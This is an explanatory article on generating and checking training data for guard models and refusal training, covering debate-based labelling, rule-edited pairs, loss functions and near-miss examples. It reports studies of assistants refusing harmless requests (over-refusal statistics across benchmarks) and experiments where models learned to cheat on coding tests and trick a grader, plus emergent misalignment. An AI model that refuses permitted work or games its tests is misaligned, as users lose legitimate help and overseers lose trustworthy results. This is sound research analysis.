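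One of the test rules requires a chatbot to send a special message when a user "repeats or rephrases the same message 3 times". In Mazza and Levi's worked example, the generator had to write a negative case in which a small change of wording reverses the meaning. It wrote a conversation about a parlay, a bet made up of several "legs". The user asks whether adding legs increases the possible payout, then whether adding legs decreases it, then whether removing legs decreases it.

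In the first round, one judge accepted the negative label and the other objected that all three questions were versions of the same question. In the second round, the judges swapped positions. The generator then replaced the question about whether adding legs decreases the payout with one about cashing out before all the games finish.

The new case has the right label, but it no longer tests whether a reversed question counts as a repetition. Only two of the user's questions are now alike, so the rule doesn't apply either way. The debate made the label safer by moving the case away from the boundary, so a classifier trained on this case would learn nothing about reversed questions.

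At other times the debate caught a plain mistake. One rule required plans to use only listed tools, and the generator wrote a supposedly valid plan that used an unlisted one. One judge missed this at first but rejected the plan after reading the other judge's objection.

The advocate's role is more questionable. It defends the label whether or not the label is right, so its vote isn't evidence, though its arguments may be useful. In a debate over whether an explanation of vaccine ingredients was health advice, the lenient judge changed its vote partly because "both other agents" disagreed with it, and one of those agents was the advocate.

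Mazza and Levi generated 1,000 training cases for each of four tasks. The table shows the accuracy of GPT-4.1-nano, a small model, before and after training. People labelled or constructed the cases in the human tests. The synthetic tests contain new cases that a similar pipeline generated and a person checked.

| Task | Human test, before | Human test, after | Synthetic test, before | Synthetic test, after |
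|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated messages | 52% | 96% | 60% | 93% |
| Employee locations | 70% | 87% | 85% | 98% |
| Valid plans | 52% | 93% | 53% | 98% |
| Health advice | 80% | 89% | 91% | 99% |

The trained model did at least as well on the human tests as GPT-5-mini, which had written and judged its training data. On health advice it did much better, scoring 89% against 73%. This suggests that a model trained on a generator's checked output can outperform the generator, although the tests have only 112 to 200 cases each, so small differences mean little.

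On health advice, the trained model got 99% of the synthetic cases right but 89% of the human ones, so its error rate was about eleven times as high on the human test. GPT-4.1-nano already had a gap of 11 points before training. On employee locations, the gap shrank from 15 points to 11 after training. The human tests may be harder, or the people who labelled them may have drawn the rule's boundary differently. Training could also create a gap, because the synthetic test shares the generator's habits, but a clear gap appeared after training only on valid plans. Whatever the cause, a firm that relied on the synthetic test alone would badly underestimate its classifier's errors on health advice and employee locations.

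To find out whether verification matters, Mazza and Levi compared three ways of producing the data.

| Checking method | Human test | Synthetic test |
|---|---|---|
| Debate and rewriting | 85% | 99% |
| None | 58% | 65% |
| One model criticises and revises its own cases | 53% | 65% |

The differences are large, and they suggest that asking a generator to check its own work can be useless. The experiment doesn't show how much the debate contributes, because the unchecked version also lacked the filtering and the rewriting, and no version had two judges vote once without hearing arguments. Such a panel might do nearly as well, since in most of the 1,350 debates the researchers examined for the planning task, both judges accepted the target label from the start.

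In a separate test, accuracy rose as the generator used more of the values it had listed for the dimensions. The gains were large at first and then levelled off, so a moderate number of well-chosen values may be enough.

### Changing the rule instead of the case

When a guard model receives the rule along with each conversation, developers can make a pair by keeping the conversation the same and changing the rule so that the correct label changes. Here are three versions of the employee-location rule applied to the same two events.

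| Rule | Dispatcher receives a technician's coordinates | Customer receives the head office's coordinates |
|---|---|---|
| Never disclose employees' coordinates | Violation | No violation |
| Never disclose employees' coordinates to customers | No violation | No violation |
| Never disclose the coordinates of employees or company buildings | Violation | Violation |

This method has an advantage over edited conversations because the conversation text is identical in both halves of a pair. No cue in the text can predict which half is the violation, so the guard model has to use the rule.

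*SingGuard* (2026) applied this to a text and image guard model from the Chinese company Ant Group. Its developers took existing cases and edited the rules by widening or narrowing them, adding exemptions, or changing what evidence or intent they required. They then relabeled each case according to the edited rule.

The model can still learn to predict the label from a superficial feature of the rule. For example, if every rule with an exemption came with the label "safe", the model could learn to look for exemptions without reading what they exempt. The developers avoided this by including edits that leave the label unchanged as well as edits that change it in either direction. They also varied the order, length and titles of the rules.

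Some of the rules were entirely new. For an existing case, a model proposed a rule, such as a ban on certain health or financial advice, and the label the case should get under it. Other models then checked that the rule was general, didn't duplicate an existing one and applied to the case. On tests with changing rules, the general model Qwen3-VL-8B was 64.65% accurate, while the trained guard model reached 74.15% in its slowest mode, which considers the rules one by one. The edited rules may account for only part of this gain, because the guard model was also trained on millions of other examples.

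*AdaGuard* (Feng, Ding and colleagues, 2026) combines both kinds of edit. Its guard models read records of what an AI agent did with its tools, such as sending a document. In some pairs, the record stays the same while the rule's permissions, thresholds or exceptions change. For instance, a failed attempt to delete a file breaks a ban on trying to delete files but not a ban on deleting them. In other pairs, the rule stays the same while a fact in the record changes, such as whether the agent had authorisation or whether it refused. The researchers also reordered and renumbered rules to teach the models that these changes don't matter.

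They trained on 10,939 examples, with between 1 and 100 rules in each policy. The results depend strongly on whose test one uses.

| Guard model | Feng and colleagues' test | DynaBench |
|---|---|---|
| AdaGuard, 4 billion parameters | 89.30% | 71.82% |
| AdaGuard, 8 billion parameters | 89.50% | 76.80% |
| DynaGuard, 8 billion parameters | 64.10% | 80.11% |

Hoover and colleagues trained the DynaGuard model on DynaBench data. Each family does best on the test that came with its own training data and loses 13 to 17 points on the other. Some of this loss is expected, since DynaBench consists of conversations and the new test mostly of agents' actions. But it also means that training on many different rules hasn't yet produced a guard model that applies any rule equally well to any material. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that controlled ablations are still needed to show which training choices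 produce the gains.

Edited rules are of little use to an assistant or classifier that has learned a single fixed rule and never reads its text, so developers still have to edit the cases.

### Checking labels when the rule is vague

A verifier can only check a case against its own interpretation of the rule. This is enough to catch an obvious leak, but not to determine whether a user has rephrased a question by reversing it.

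It is also unclear whether the repeated-message rule counts the user's original message towards the three. In the parlay example, Mazza and Levi say the negative label covers up to three repetitions of the same message. On that reading, the original conversation was a negative case even if all three questions were the same, and the objecting judge was wrong. If the count includes the original message and three is already too many, the objection was reasonable. More debate wouldn't settle this, because the answer depends on what the firm wanted.

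Agreement between a lenient and a strict judge is useful because it shows that a case is clear enough for both, but a training set made only of such cases leaves a gap around the boundary. In the earlier number example, suppose people disagree about every number from 50 to 59. The judges accept negative cases up to 49 and positive cases from 60, so every threshold from 50 to 60 fits the data. The trained classifier will still give an answer for 55, but neither the firm nor the judges will have chosen that answer.

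Both judges are copies of GPT-5-mini, so if they agree on a vague case, such as the technician's street, they may agree only because they tend to interpret such cases the same way.

People have the same difficulty. Wen, Mo and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Efficient Guardrails for Compliance*, had a model write rules for existing records of web agents, then removed rules that were too broad or impossible to check. A model did most of the labelling, following examples from people, and human reviewers handled the uncertain cases. People who relabelled 287 pairs of rules and records agreed with 89.8% of the original labels. The disagreements, about 29 pairs, came mainly from ambiguous rules or from records that required specialised knowledge. The researchers had already removed the worst rules, so agreement could easily be lower for a firm's unedited policy.

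Developers have handled disputed cases differently. For *SingGuard*, developers sent ambiguous cases to several models and kept only those on which the models gave consistent answers, which favours clear cases, as BARRED does. For *HaloGuard 1.0*, developers reviewing benchmark errors left 41 of the 1,420 cases unresolved and still counted them as mistakes.

Rejected cases can also reveal problems with the rule itself. *HaloGuard 1.0* logged them, and when harmless cases for one policy repeatedly drifted into harmful detail, it treated this as a sign that the policy or its instructions needed work. A firm could do the same with its own rule. For example, if judges disagree on 40% of the cases about streets but only 5% of those about head offices, someone should ask the rule's author about streets before generating more conversations.

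## What the training objective does with a negative example

Once a case has a checked label, the developer still has to choose a loss, the formula whose value training reduces. This choice partly determines what the model learns from the case. For example, if an assistant wrongly refuses to give the head office's coordinates, training with one loss can lead it to give them, while training with another can change only the wording of its refusal.

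Suppose the assistant starts its answer to the head-office request with one of four words. It starts with "Sorry" 60% of the time and "Unfortunately" 25%, and both lead to a refusal. It starts with "Our" (as in "Our head office is at") 10% of the time and "Which" (as in "Which office do you mean?") 5%. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* also focuses on the first token (a word or piece of a word), citing earlier evidence that this token largely determines whether a model refuses.

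### Five losses on one request

A model gives each possible next token v a score s(v), then converts the scores into probabilities p(v) that add up to 1. In the table, p₀ is the probability under a frozen copy of the original model, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ).

| Loss | Formula | Raises | Lowers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | −log p(right) | The right token | All other tokens, likelier ones more |
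| Unlikelihood | −log(1 − p(bad)) | All other tokens, likelier ones more | The bad token |
| CRINGE | log(1 + exp(s(bad) − s(alt))) | One alternative token, alt | The bad token |
| DPO | −log σ(β log[p(good)/p₀(good)] − β log[p(bad)/p₀(bad)]) | The preferred answer, relative to the rejected one | The rejected answer, relative to the preferred one |
| Drift penalty | Σ p₀(v) log[p₀(v)/p(v)] | Tokens that have become less likely than in the original model | Tokens that have become likelier |

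Fine-tuning ordinarily uses cross-entropy loss, summed over all the tokens of an answer. *Neural Text Degeneration with Unlikelihood Training* (Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues, 2019) introduced the unlikelihood loss to stop models repeating themselves. *The CRINGE Loss* (Adolphs, Gao and colleagues, 2022) compares the bad token with an alternative drawn at random from the model's own top predictions. Both methods also use cross-entropy on good text.

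Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues designed DPO for pairs of whole answers in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023). The penalty for drifting from the original model is a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the two models agree. A larger β keeps the model closer to the original. Each pair changes the model less as the model learns to rank that pair correctly.

The next table shows one update with each loss. It assumes a step size of 1, β = 1 and scores that can move independently.

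| Update | "Sorry" | "Unfortunately" | "Our" | "Which" | All refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 25% | 10% | 5% | 85% |
| Cross-entropy on "Our" | 40% | 24% | 30% | 6% | 64% |
| Unlikelihood on "Sorry" | 38% | 42% | 13% | 6% | 80% |
| CRINGE on "Sorry", drawing "Unfortunately" | 31% | 53% | 10% | 5% | 84% |
| DPO, "Our" over "Sorry" | 44% | 30% | 20% | 6% | 74% |
| Drift penalty | 60% | 25% | 10% | 5% | 85% |

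Unlikelihood makes "Sorry" much less likely, but most of the lost probability goes to "Unfortunately". CRINGE has the same problem when it draws "Unfortunately" as the alternative. If it can draw any of the other three words, this happens five times in eight. Adolphs and colleagues acknowledge that CRINGE assumes a model already good enough to suggest reasonable alternatives. An assistant that over-refuses doesn't meet that condition on the head-office request. Cross-entropy and DPO do better here because the developer has supplied the right answer.

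The drift penalty has no effect at the start of training, and later it would preserve the original model's over-refusal. It helps only where the original model was right. For example, if the original model started its response with "Our" 90% of the time and training on other requests reduced this to 40%, the penalty would push the rate back up.

Training on other requests can have this effect because the model answers them all with the same weights. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* gives an approximation for how training on a request x with answer y changes the answer to another request x′:

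change in log p(answer to x′) ≈ −η · A(x′) · K(x′, x) · G(x, y)

Here η is the step size, G is the error on the training example, and A depends on the model's current answer to x′. K measures how similarly the network processes the two requests, so it is usually large for a minimal pair. Teaching the assistant to refuse the technician request therefore also pushes it towards refusing the head-office request. Training on the head-office request with the right answer pushes the other way, and the two pushes largely cancel for what the requests have in common.

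Losses that make unwanted text less likely can still work well in the cases a prohibition covers. Adolphs and colleagues trained a chatbot with 400 million parameters on examples of good and toxic replies, then sent it toxic messages. A classifier rated 59.4% of the original chatbot's replies as safe, compared with 86.7% after unlikelihood training and 94.5% after one round of training with the CRINGE loss. Further training on the chatbot's own replies raised this to 99.9%. The same classifier had labelled those replies for training, which inflates the last figure, but a separate safety checker also found a strong improvement.

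In ordinary conversation, the chatbot's replies stayed about as close to human ones as before. But the tests didn't include messages that look toxic but deserve a direct answer. The trained chatbot answered one obscene message with sympathy and a question about pets. That reply is safe, but a chatbot that deflects every message containing a rude word could equally have given it.

### When pushing an answer down goes wrong

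DPO's loss falls whenever the preferred answer becomes more likely relative to the rejected one, even if both become less likely. If the preferred answer falls from 10% to 5% and the rejected one from 60% to 6%, the loss with β = 1 drops from 0.69 to 0.18. The other 89% of the probability is then on answers that the developer never ranked.

This didn't happen in the table because the scores could move independently. *Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) explains that in a real model they all depend on the same internal state. In a simplified example, "Never" is at −2, "No" at −1 and "Yes" at +1 on a scale from denial to agreement, and each word's score is its position multiplied by the model's state. To make "No" gain on "Never", training moves the state by the difference between their positions, which is +1. The scores then change by −2 for "Never", −1 for "No"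 and +1 for "Yes". "No" now scores higher than "Never", as intended, but "Yes" has gained on both.

Razin and colleagues observed this in several models they trained to agree or disagree with a single statement. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 85% to as little as 1%, averaged over ten runs, while the probability of "Yes" rose.

Refusal rates can fall in the same way. Razin and colleagues used preference training to try to make Llama-3-8B-Instruct refuse more unsafe requests, but its refusal rate on a safety benchmark fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. The drop was worst when the model represented the preferred and rejected answers similarly. Removing such pairs largely prevented it and worked better than adding a cross-entropy loss on the preferred answers.

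This is not an argument against minimal pairs, because only their requests are similar. For both the technician request and the head-office request, the choice is between giving coordinates and refusing, which are very different answers. Training the model to prefer a polite refusal to a curt one would be risky, because those answers are similar.

Pushing down an answer that the model already rarely gives causes a different problem, because the probability moves to the answer that was already most likely. Suppose a developer penalises "Which" in the example by directly reducing log p("Which"). After one step of size 1, "Sorry" rises from 60% to 71%, while "Our" falls from 10% to 7%. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) calls this the squeezing effect, which is stronger the less likely the penalised answer was. *SPS* (2026) extends the analysis to whole answers in reinforcement learning.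 Unlikelihood has a weaker effect here because its push shrinks along with the probability of the bad token.

Penalizing an unlikely, unrelated answer could make an over-refusing assistant more confident in its refusals. Rejected answers are more useful to developers when they are ones the model would actually give.

### Text marked "do not use"

Training with cross-entropy raises the probability of the training text, even when that text comes with a warning to avoid it. In Enkhbayar's experiment, training on insecure code raised the rate of insecure code from 16.7% to 76.7% when the examples carried a warning and to 83.3% when they didn't.

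Enkhbayar gives no sample sizes, but the rates fit 5, 25 and 23 insecure outputs out of 30. If those are the counts, a rough 95% interval for the increase after training with warnings runs from 40 to 80 percentage points, so the increase is very unlikely to be due to chance. The interval for the effect of the warning runs from a 27-point reduction in insecure outputs to a 14-point increase. Enkhbayar is right to call the rates with and without warnings statistically indistinguishable, but a useful reduction could easily go undetected in a sample of this size. Neither interval accounts for variation between training runs.

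Training on prose descriptions of vulnerabilities, without code, gave a rate of 33.3%, and training on extra secure code gave 10%. With 30 outputs per condition, neither rate differs reliably from the original 16.7%. The study tested one kind of content, and Enkhbayar notes that larger models may behave differently.

Moving the statement from the training text to the request may work better. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) changed training requests to ask explicitly for the bad behaviour, such as code that passes only the given tests. In four settings, the models then learned less of that behaviour. A plausible reason is that the request already accounts for the bad answer, so training does less to change how the model responds to ordinary requests.

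None of this counts against negative cases with correct answers, because what matters is which tokens the loss raises. The same insecure code can appear in training in several ways:

| Use of the insecure code | Tokens that training makes more likely |
|---|---|
| Text to imitate, with a warning | The warning and the insecure code |
| A case for a classifier | The label "insecure" |
| Part of a request to repair it | The repaired code |
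| A rejected answer in DPO | The preferred code, relative to the insecure code |

A positive case in which an agent leaks a technician's position doesn't teach a guard model to leak positions, as long as the developer computes the loss only on the label. Computing the loss on the whole conversation would also train the model to write leaks. Developers need to take similar care with documents that explain a model spec by quoting bad behaviour.

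### Correct answers in the wrong context

Training on correct answers can still teach a model to apply them too broadly. In *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion*, Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026) trained four models of 3 to 8 billion parameters on sets of 1,000 examples whose answers suited their questions. They then asked the models questions where similar advice would be wrong. Another model judged how often their answers were misaligned, meaning unsafe, unfair or otherwise contrary to accepted values.

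| Training answers | Test questions | Misaligned before | Misaligned after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selecting farm animals by sex | Equal treatment of men and women | 0.6–3.4% | 29.2–51.1% |
| Keeping and sharing research data | Handling users' private data | 0.2–2.4% | 11.9–31.2% |
| Descriptions of risky acts, such as animals leaping from cliffs | People's physical safety | 6.3–25.8% | 17.0–31.4% |

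The ranges cover the four models. The rates aren't estimates for ordinary use, because the researchers wrote the test questions to resemble the training questions and then made them more challenging. Rewording the questions reduced the effect but didn't remove it, so shared vocabulary was only part of the cause. In a smaller experiment with 391 examples from an existing dataset, Dolly, training on harmless questions about which option to avoid also made models more willing to pick out groups of people to avoid.

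The first training set on data handling included examples of when to recommend keeping data but none of when not to. Adding as many as 4,000 general safety examples didn't reliably help, but adding just 50 correct answers about users' private data brought the rate back to roughly its original level. This is some of the most direct evidence that a few examples from just outside a behaviour's proper scope can correct a problem that a large amount of general safety data can't. However, the 50 examples came from the same generated set as the test questions, so the result doesn't show that the models would handle other kinds of private data correctly.

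The appliance repair firm could have the same problem in reverse. If its training data contained hundreds of requests for office coordinates and few for technicians' positions, the assistant could learn to give out coordinates in general. To prevent this, the firm has to identify which contexts are at risk, which Bakman and colleagues say may be difficult. Standard tests barely detected the problem in their experiments, as misaligned answers hardly increased on the safe prompts of XSTest.

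### Limiting how far the lesson spreads

Bakman and colleagues trace the effect to the original models' internal representations of the training and test questions. These were similar, so fine-tuning shifted both sets of representations in similar directions. When the researchers reduced this similarity during training, misaligned answers became less common in most settings, which suggests that the similarity was part of the cause.

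How much two tasks share inside a model may depend on how the model first learned them. Bruijns, Rubruck and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning*, trained tiny two-layer networks to copy either the first or the last symbol of a string, depending on the preceding examples. They used a balanced curriculum, which mixed the two tasks equally throughout, and an imbalanced one, which started at 90:10 and gradually moved to 50:50. They then fine-tuned each network to refuse one task, with the other task making up 10% of the examples.

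Networks trained on the balanced curriculum often refused the permitted task, especially early in fine-tuning, while those trained on the imbalanced one rarely did. The balanced networks used the same pathway for both tasks, so a change meant for one also affected the other. Disabling their second attention layer reduced accuracy to 51.9% on copying the first symbol and 42.9% on copying the last. In the imbalanced networks, disabling that layer reduced accuracy on the first symbol to about 2%, but accuracy on the last stayed at 99.1%.

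The same fine-tuning examples and loss can therefore produce different amounts of over-refusal, depending on what the network learned earlier. But the comparison uses only the 22 of 100 balanced networks that had learned to solve new examples of both tasks, and Bruijns and colleagues say it is unclear whether the effect occurs in large language models. "Balanced" here describes the order of pretraining, so the result is no reason to use unequal numbers of positive and negative cases in fine-tuning.

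Developers who can't repeat pretraining can restrict which weights fine-tuning changes. *C-ΔΘ* (Kasliwal, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) used pairs of harmful and harmless requests on the same topic to find the weights most involved in refusing, typically under 5% of the total. It then changed those weights using only the harmful requests. For crime, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's refusals of harmful requests rose from 42.2% to 83.6%, and its refusals of harmless ones rose from 1.2% to 2.6%. With a similar method that didn't select weights this way, the model refused 86.0% of harmful requests and 15.4% of harmless ones. For hate speech, however, selecting the weights made almost no difference to refusals of harmless requests.

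A drift penalty lets all the weights change but preserves the model's answers in chosen contexts. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studies contexts set by a system prompt, the standing instructions that precede a conversation. It proposes that models have a default persona, the assistant that appears when there is no system prompt, which also influences behaviour under other prompts. Across 120 fine-tuned models, a behaviour tended to spread more widely when the training prompt produced internal states close to those of the default persona. The correlation averaged 0.72 for Qwen3-4B and 0.59 for Llama-3.1-8B.

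They then added a penalty for drifting from the original model when there is no system prompt:

loss = cross-entropy under the training prompt + drift penalty under the default prompt

In separate experiments, Qwen3-4B was trained to mention goblins and to cheat on coding tests, both under the prompt "You are a helpful assistant".

| Behaviour | Penalty | Rate under the training prompt | Average rate under other prompts |
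|---|---|---|---|
| Mentioning goblins | No | 56.0% | 39.4% |
| Mentioning goblins | Yes | 61.0% | 4.5% |
| Cheating on tests | No | 69.0% | 69.5% |
| Cheating on tests | Yes | 74.2% | 10.7% |

The penalty confined both behaviours without weakening them where they were wanted, and it also worked on prompts it didn't directly cover. The confinement was less complete on Llama-3.1-8B, where the cheating rate was still 24.5% under other prompts. Ordinary cross-entropy on answers sampled from the original model worked about as well as the penalty. This is much the same as training on negative cases with correct answers, except that the original model supplies the answers.

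In a reinforcement learning experiment, the effect of a drift penalty depended on the prompt it was applied under. Zhao and colleagues rewarded Qwen3-4B for solving coding problems, using a grader that the model could trick. Under the training prompt, accuracy rose from 38.0% to 45.4%, but the model cheated in 49.8% of its answers. Applying the penalty under the training prompt eliminated the cheating but limited accuracy to 40.7%. Applying it under the default prompt gave 44.2% accuracy and 0.2% cheating. Applied this way, the penalty prevented cheating everywhere rather than confining it to the training prompt. Inoculation prompting left cheating rates of 23.3% to 45.1% across four prompts, a much worse result than in the experiments by Wichers and colleagues.

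The firm's assistant receives requests from technicians and from head office under the same system prompt, so preserving the default persona wouldn't separate them. The firm would have to apply the penalty to permitted requests, after checking that the original model answers them correctly. López-Ávila and colleagues also mix losses when training refusals. Zhao and colleagues leave open whether their findings extend to contexts that a conversation only implies.

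Experiments that separate contexts by subject are closer to the firm's problem. Anna and Ed, in *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy*, used a drift penalty to train models that gave bad medical advice but behaved normally on other subjects. Without such a penalty, training on bad advice in one area can make a model misbehave much more generally. Soligo et al. (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*, report that the general misbehaviour reaches a lower loss than the narrow kind and is more robust to disturbances. So even if a model can learn a narrow behaviour, it may not do so when the loss covers only cases inside that behaviour's scope.

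Azarbal, Clarke and colleagues compared seven ways of using a limited set of well-behaved answers to prevent unwanted generalisation. Adding the answers to the training data wasn't enough. A drift penalty on the same kind of data outperformed more sophisticated methods, perhaps because it preserves the probabilities of all possible next tokens, not just the tokens in one sample answer. But with all the methods, better protection against misbehaviour reduced the new capability that the training was meant to add.

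## Near misses and the problem of refusing too much

Assistants trained to refuse harmful requests often refuse harmless ones too. This is the best-studied case of a model learning a rule too broadly. The obvious remedy is to train on near misses, which are harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. How well this works depends on how closely the near misses resemble the harmful requests in the training data, and it usually makes the model comply with some harmful requests it would otherwise have refused.

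Researchers measure over-refusal with collections of harmless requests that look dangerous. XSTest has 250 safe prompts and 200 unsafe ones, all written by people. OR-Bench has about 80,000 harmless prompts written by a model, in ten categories that assistants often refuse, and a smaller set of especially hard ones. FalseReject contains requests that are harmless in context, and developers can use it for training as well as testing.

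Current assistants do well on the oldest of these tests and much worse on newer ones. In *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, Jordan (2026) found that production models refused 0.4% to 2.8% of XSTest's safe prompts but 15.2% to 45.2% of the prompts in FalseReject. In *RefusalBench* (2026), three models refused more than half of a set of biology requests written to be legitimate research. GPT-5.5 refused 57.9% of these legitimate requests and 51.9% of the borderline ones, so it did not refuse the riskier requests more often.

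### Harmless wording that triggers refusals

If a user asks for help making a testimonial video in which actors pose as genuine customers, only the deception is harmful. A model that learns to refuse this request can also come to associate refusal with its harmless wording, such as "create a video" and "endorse my product". Xue and colleagues call such wording a refusal trigger.

To find the triggers, they had GPT-4o remove the harmful part of each harmful training request and keep everything else. A request to "break into a locked filing cabinet and steal sensitive documents" became one about opening the cabinet and retrieving documents "legally and securely". They kept a rewritten request only if GPT-4o would answer it. Each result is a near miss matched to a particular harmful request.

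GPT-4o then reworded each near miss in three ways. The first kept all the content, the second could drop one detail, and the third could drop several. In the filing-cabinet example, the third version is "Discuss how to safely obtain documents from an office environment", which doesn't mention the cabinet. The table gives refusal rates for an "uncensored" Llama 3, a version modified to refuse very little.

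| Harmless request | Before training | Trained on refusals only | Trained on refusals and ordinary answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matched near miss | 3.6% | 100% | 71.4% |
| Same content, new wording | 3.2% | 100% | 70.6% |
| One detail dropped | 3.2% | 99.6% | 64.3% |
| Several details dropped | 2.0% | 96.4% | 45.4% |

When training included ordinary answers, the model refused less often the further requests were from its harmful training data, though it still refused 45% of the most distant ones. Llama 2 showed the same pattern under a different kind of refusal training, refusing 66.9% of the closest requests and 31.7% of the most distant. Training doesn't explain the whole difference, because the original Llama 2 had also refused the closest requests more often than the most distant ones (22.2% against 3.2%). Training raised refusals by 45 percentage points for the closest requests and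 29 for the most distant.

Xue and colleagues also examined the hidden states of a Llama 2 model they had trained on refusals alone. They gave it everyday requests from a collection called Koala and compared its hidden state at the end of each request with its hidden states for the triggers. The requests it refused were closer to their nearest triggers than the requests it answered were.

This fits their explanation but doesn't prove it. The same model refused about 95% of the triggers, and its state at the end of a request may already reflect the refusal it is about to give. The similarity between two requests could then be a result of the model refusing both, rather than the cause.

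### 248 matched cases against 22,000 generic ones

If triggers cause over-refusal, training the model to answer them should reduce it. Xue and colleagues combined the harmful requests with either 248 matched near misses or about 22,000 ordinary instructions from the Alpaca dataset. These are the results for the uncensored Llama 3.

| Test | Measure | Before training | 22,000 generic cases | 248 matched cases |
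|---|---|---|---|---|
| Koala, everyday requests | Wrongly refused | 5.0% | 57.2% | 21.1% |
| JailbreakBench, harmless half | Wrongly refused | 10.0% | 96.0% | 56.0% |
| GSM8K, school mathematics | Wrongly refused | 0% | 95.8% | 1.0% |
| SQL-1K, database queries | Wrongly refused | 0.8% | 99.1% | 5.4% |
| OR-Bench, hard prompts | Wrongly refused | 16.8% | 99.9% | 59.2% |
| SORRY-Bench | Harmful request answered | 85.7% | 1.4% | 8.0% |
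| JailbreakBench, harmful half | Harmful request answered | 80.0% | 0% | 3.0% |
| HEx-PHI | Harmful request answered | 84.6% | 0% | 2.1% |

The matched cases led to far fewer wrong refusals with about one ninetieth of the data, but also to a few more harmful answers. The increase in harmful answers was larger when the researchers used reinforcement learning instead of fine-tuning on sample answers. The model then answered 25.3% of SORRY-Bench's harmful requests with the matched cases, compared with 8.2% with the generic ones.

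Xue and colleagues write that their method reduces over-refusal to below its level before training, but their tables mostly contradict this. They report results on five tests of harmless prompts for each of four combinations of model and training method. In 16 of these 20 results, the model trained on matched cases refused more than it had before training, while two results were equal and two were lower. On the hard OR-Bench prompts, the trained models refused 52% to 59%, compared with 5% to 17% before training.

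The model trained on generic data also did unusually badly, refusing 96% of school mathematics problems after training on 22,000 ordinary instructions. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* trained three other models on 20,000 Alpaca instructions and 1,000 refusals, and those models refused between 28% and 66% of OR-Bench prompts. The models and settings differ, but the advantage of the 248 cases might be smaller against a better-tuned baseline.

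A smaller experiment is more convincing because every version of the harmless data came from the same requests. When Xue and colleagues replaced the matched near misses with rewordings that could drop one detail, wrong refusals on Koala rose from 21.1% to 54.6%. With rewordings that could drop several, they rose to 60.3%, no better than with the generic data. Harmful answers on SORRY-Bench fell from 8.0% to 3.5% and 4.2%, respectively. The effect seems large for a change of one detail, so the exact figures need replication, but the experiment is good evidence that a near miss has to stay very close to the harmful request.

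All these rates depend on a list of phrases used to detect refusals. An evasive reply that contains none of them counts as an answer, which could make the rate of wrong refusals look too low and the rate of harmful answers look too high.

### A rule against political manipulation

Xue and colleagues studied harm in general, while López-Ávila and colleagues used a narrower rule against political manipulation, closer to one that a single organisation might write. In one of their pairs, the permitted request is to explain what role the Australian Border Force played in carrying out a 2020 refugee policy, and the forbidden one is to argue that the force's conduct was malicious and deserves condemnation.

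They built their training data for Qwen3-8B in five steps:

1. Divide politics into subtopics, and each subtopic into specific points.
2. Write forbidden requests about each point in the voices of 38 personas, from moderates to radicals, while controlling the length.
3. Have Qwen3-8B respond to each request with an added instruction to refuse.
4. Use a guard model, WildGuard, to check that the response really is a refusal.
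5. Turn each forbidden request into a boundary pair, consisting of a forbidden paraphrase and a permitted request on the same topic.

The third step often failed because Qwen3-8B complied even when told to refuse. In one version of the data, this happened with 8,009 of 40,293 requests (19.88%). A developer who discards these failures probably loses the requests the model most needs to practise refusing.

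López-Ávila and colleagues tried two repairs. One was to retry with stronger instructions, which left only 79 failures (0.20%). The other was to attach a neutral refusal borrowed from another request. They don't claim that either repair produces a better model, so the benefit of recovering these requests is still unproven.

The training used cross-entropy to teach the model to refuse forbidden requests and a drift penalty to preserve its original behaviour on permitted ones. Preserving that behaviour was reasonable because the original Qwen3-8B rarely refused permitted requests.

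Training on refusals alone reduced the rate of unsafe answers on three broad tests of harmful requests from 26.26% to 0.14%, although the training data concerned only politics. The same model's wrong refusals on XSTest had risen to 74%, so the drop in unsafe answers is not good evidence of a large gain in general safety. After longer training, a refusal-only model refused 95.6% of the forbidden halves of new boundary pairs and 63.6% of the permitted halves, averaged over two runs. It had learned some of the difference between them but still refused most of the permitted halves.

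Adding about 5,000 general harmless requests reduced the damage, especially when Qwen3-8B had written the answers itself. The model refused 15.2% of XSTest's safe prompts when trained with answers from an outside dataset, and 5.2% when trained with its own. In another version of the training data, switching to its own answers lowered the rate from 25.2% to 4.4%. Unsafe answers became slightly more common.

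One possible reason is that the drift penalty, which applies only along the text of the given answer, protects the model's normal behaviour better when the model would actually write that text. But the researchers had also checked that the model's own answers weren't refusals and hadn't checked the outside ones, so either change could be responsible.

### What the boundary pairs changed

López-Ávila and colleagues then added the permitted half of 4,986 boundary pairs to the training data. They tested the model on 1,539 new pairs, generated by the same method from an earlier set of requests.

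| Result on new pairs | Without boundary data | With boundary data |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden halves refused | 91.88% | 87.72% |
| Permitted halves refused | 32.94% | 4.16% |
| Both halves right | 59% to 67% | 84% to 88% |

The last row isn't in the paper, but it follows from the formula for pair accuracy given earlier. Without the boundary data, the model answered 67.06% of the permitted halves, so it got between 58.94% (91.88 + 67.06 − 100) and 67.06% of pairs right. With the data, it answered 95.84%, which puts pair accuracy between 83.56% and 87.72%. The improvement was therefore at least 16 points.

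The number of wrong refusals fell from 507 to 64, and the number of forbidden requests that the model failed to refuse rose from 125 to 189. That is about seven fewer wrong refusals for each additional failure to refuse.

Whether the pairs are worth adding depends on the deployment. If permitted and forbidden requests near the boundary are equally common, they are worth it as long as helping with manipulation is less than about seven times as bad as a wrong refusal. With nine permitted requests for every forbidden one, that limit rises to about 62 times as bad.

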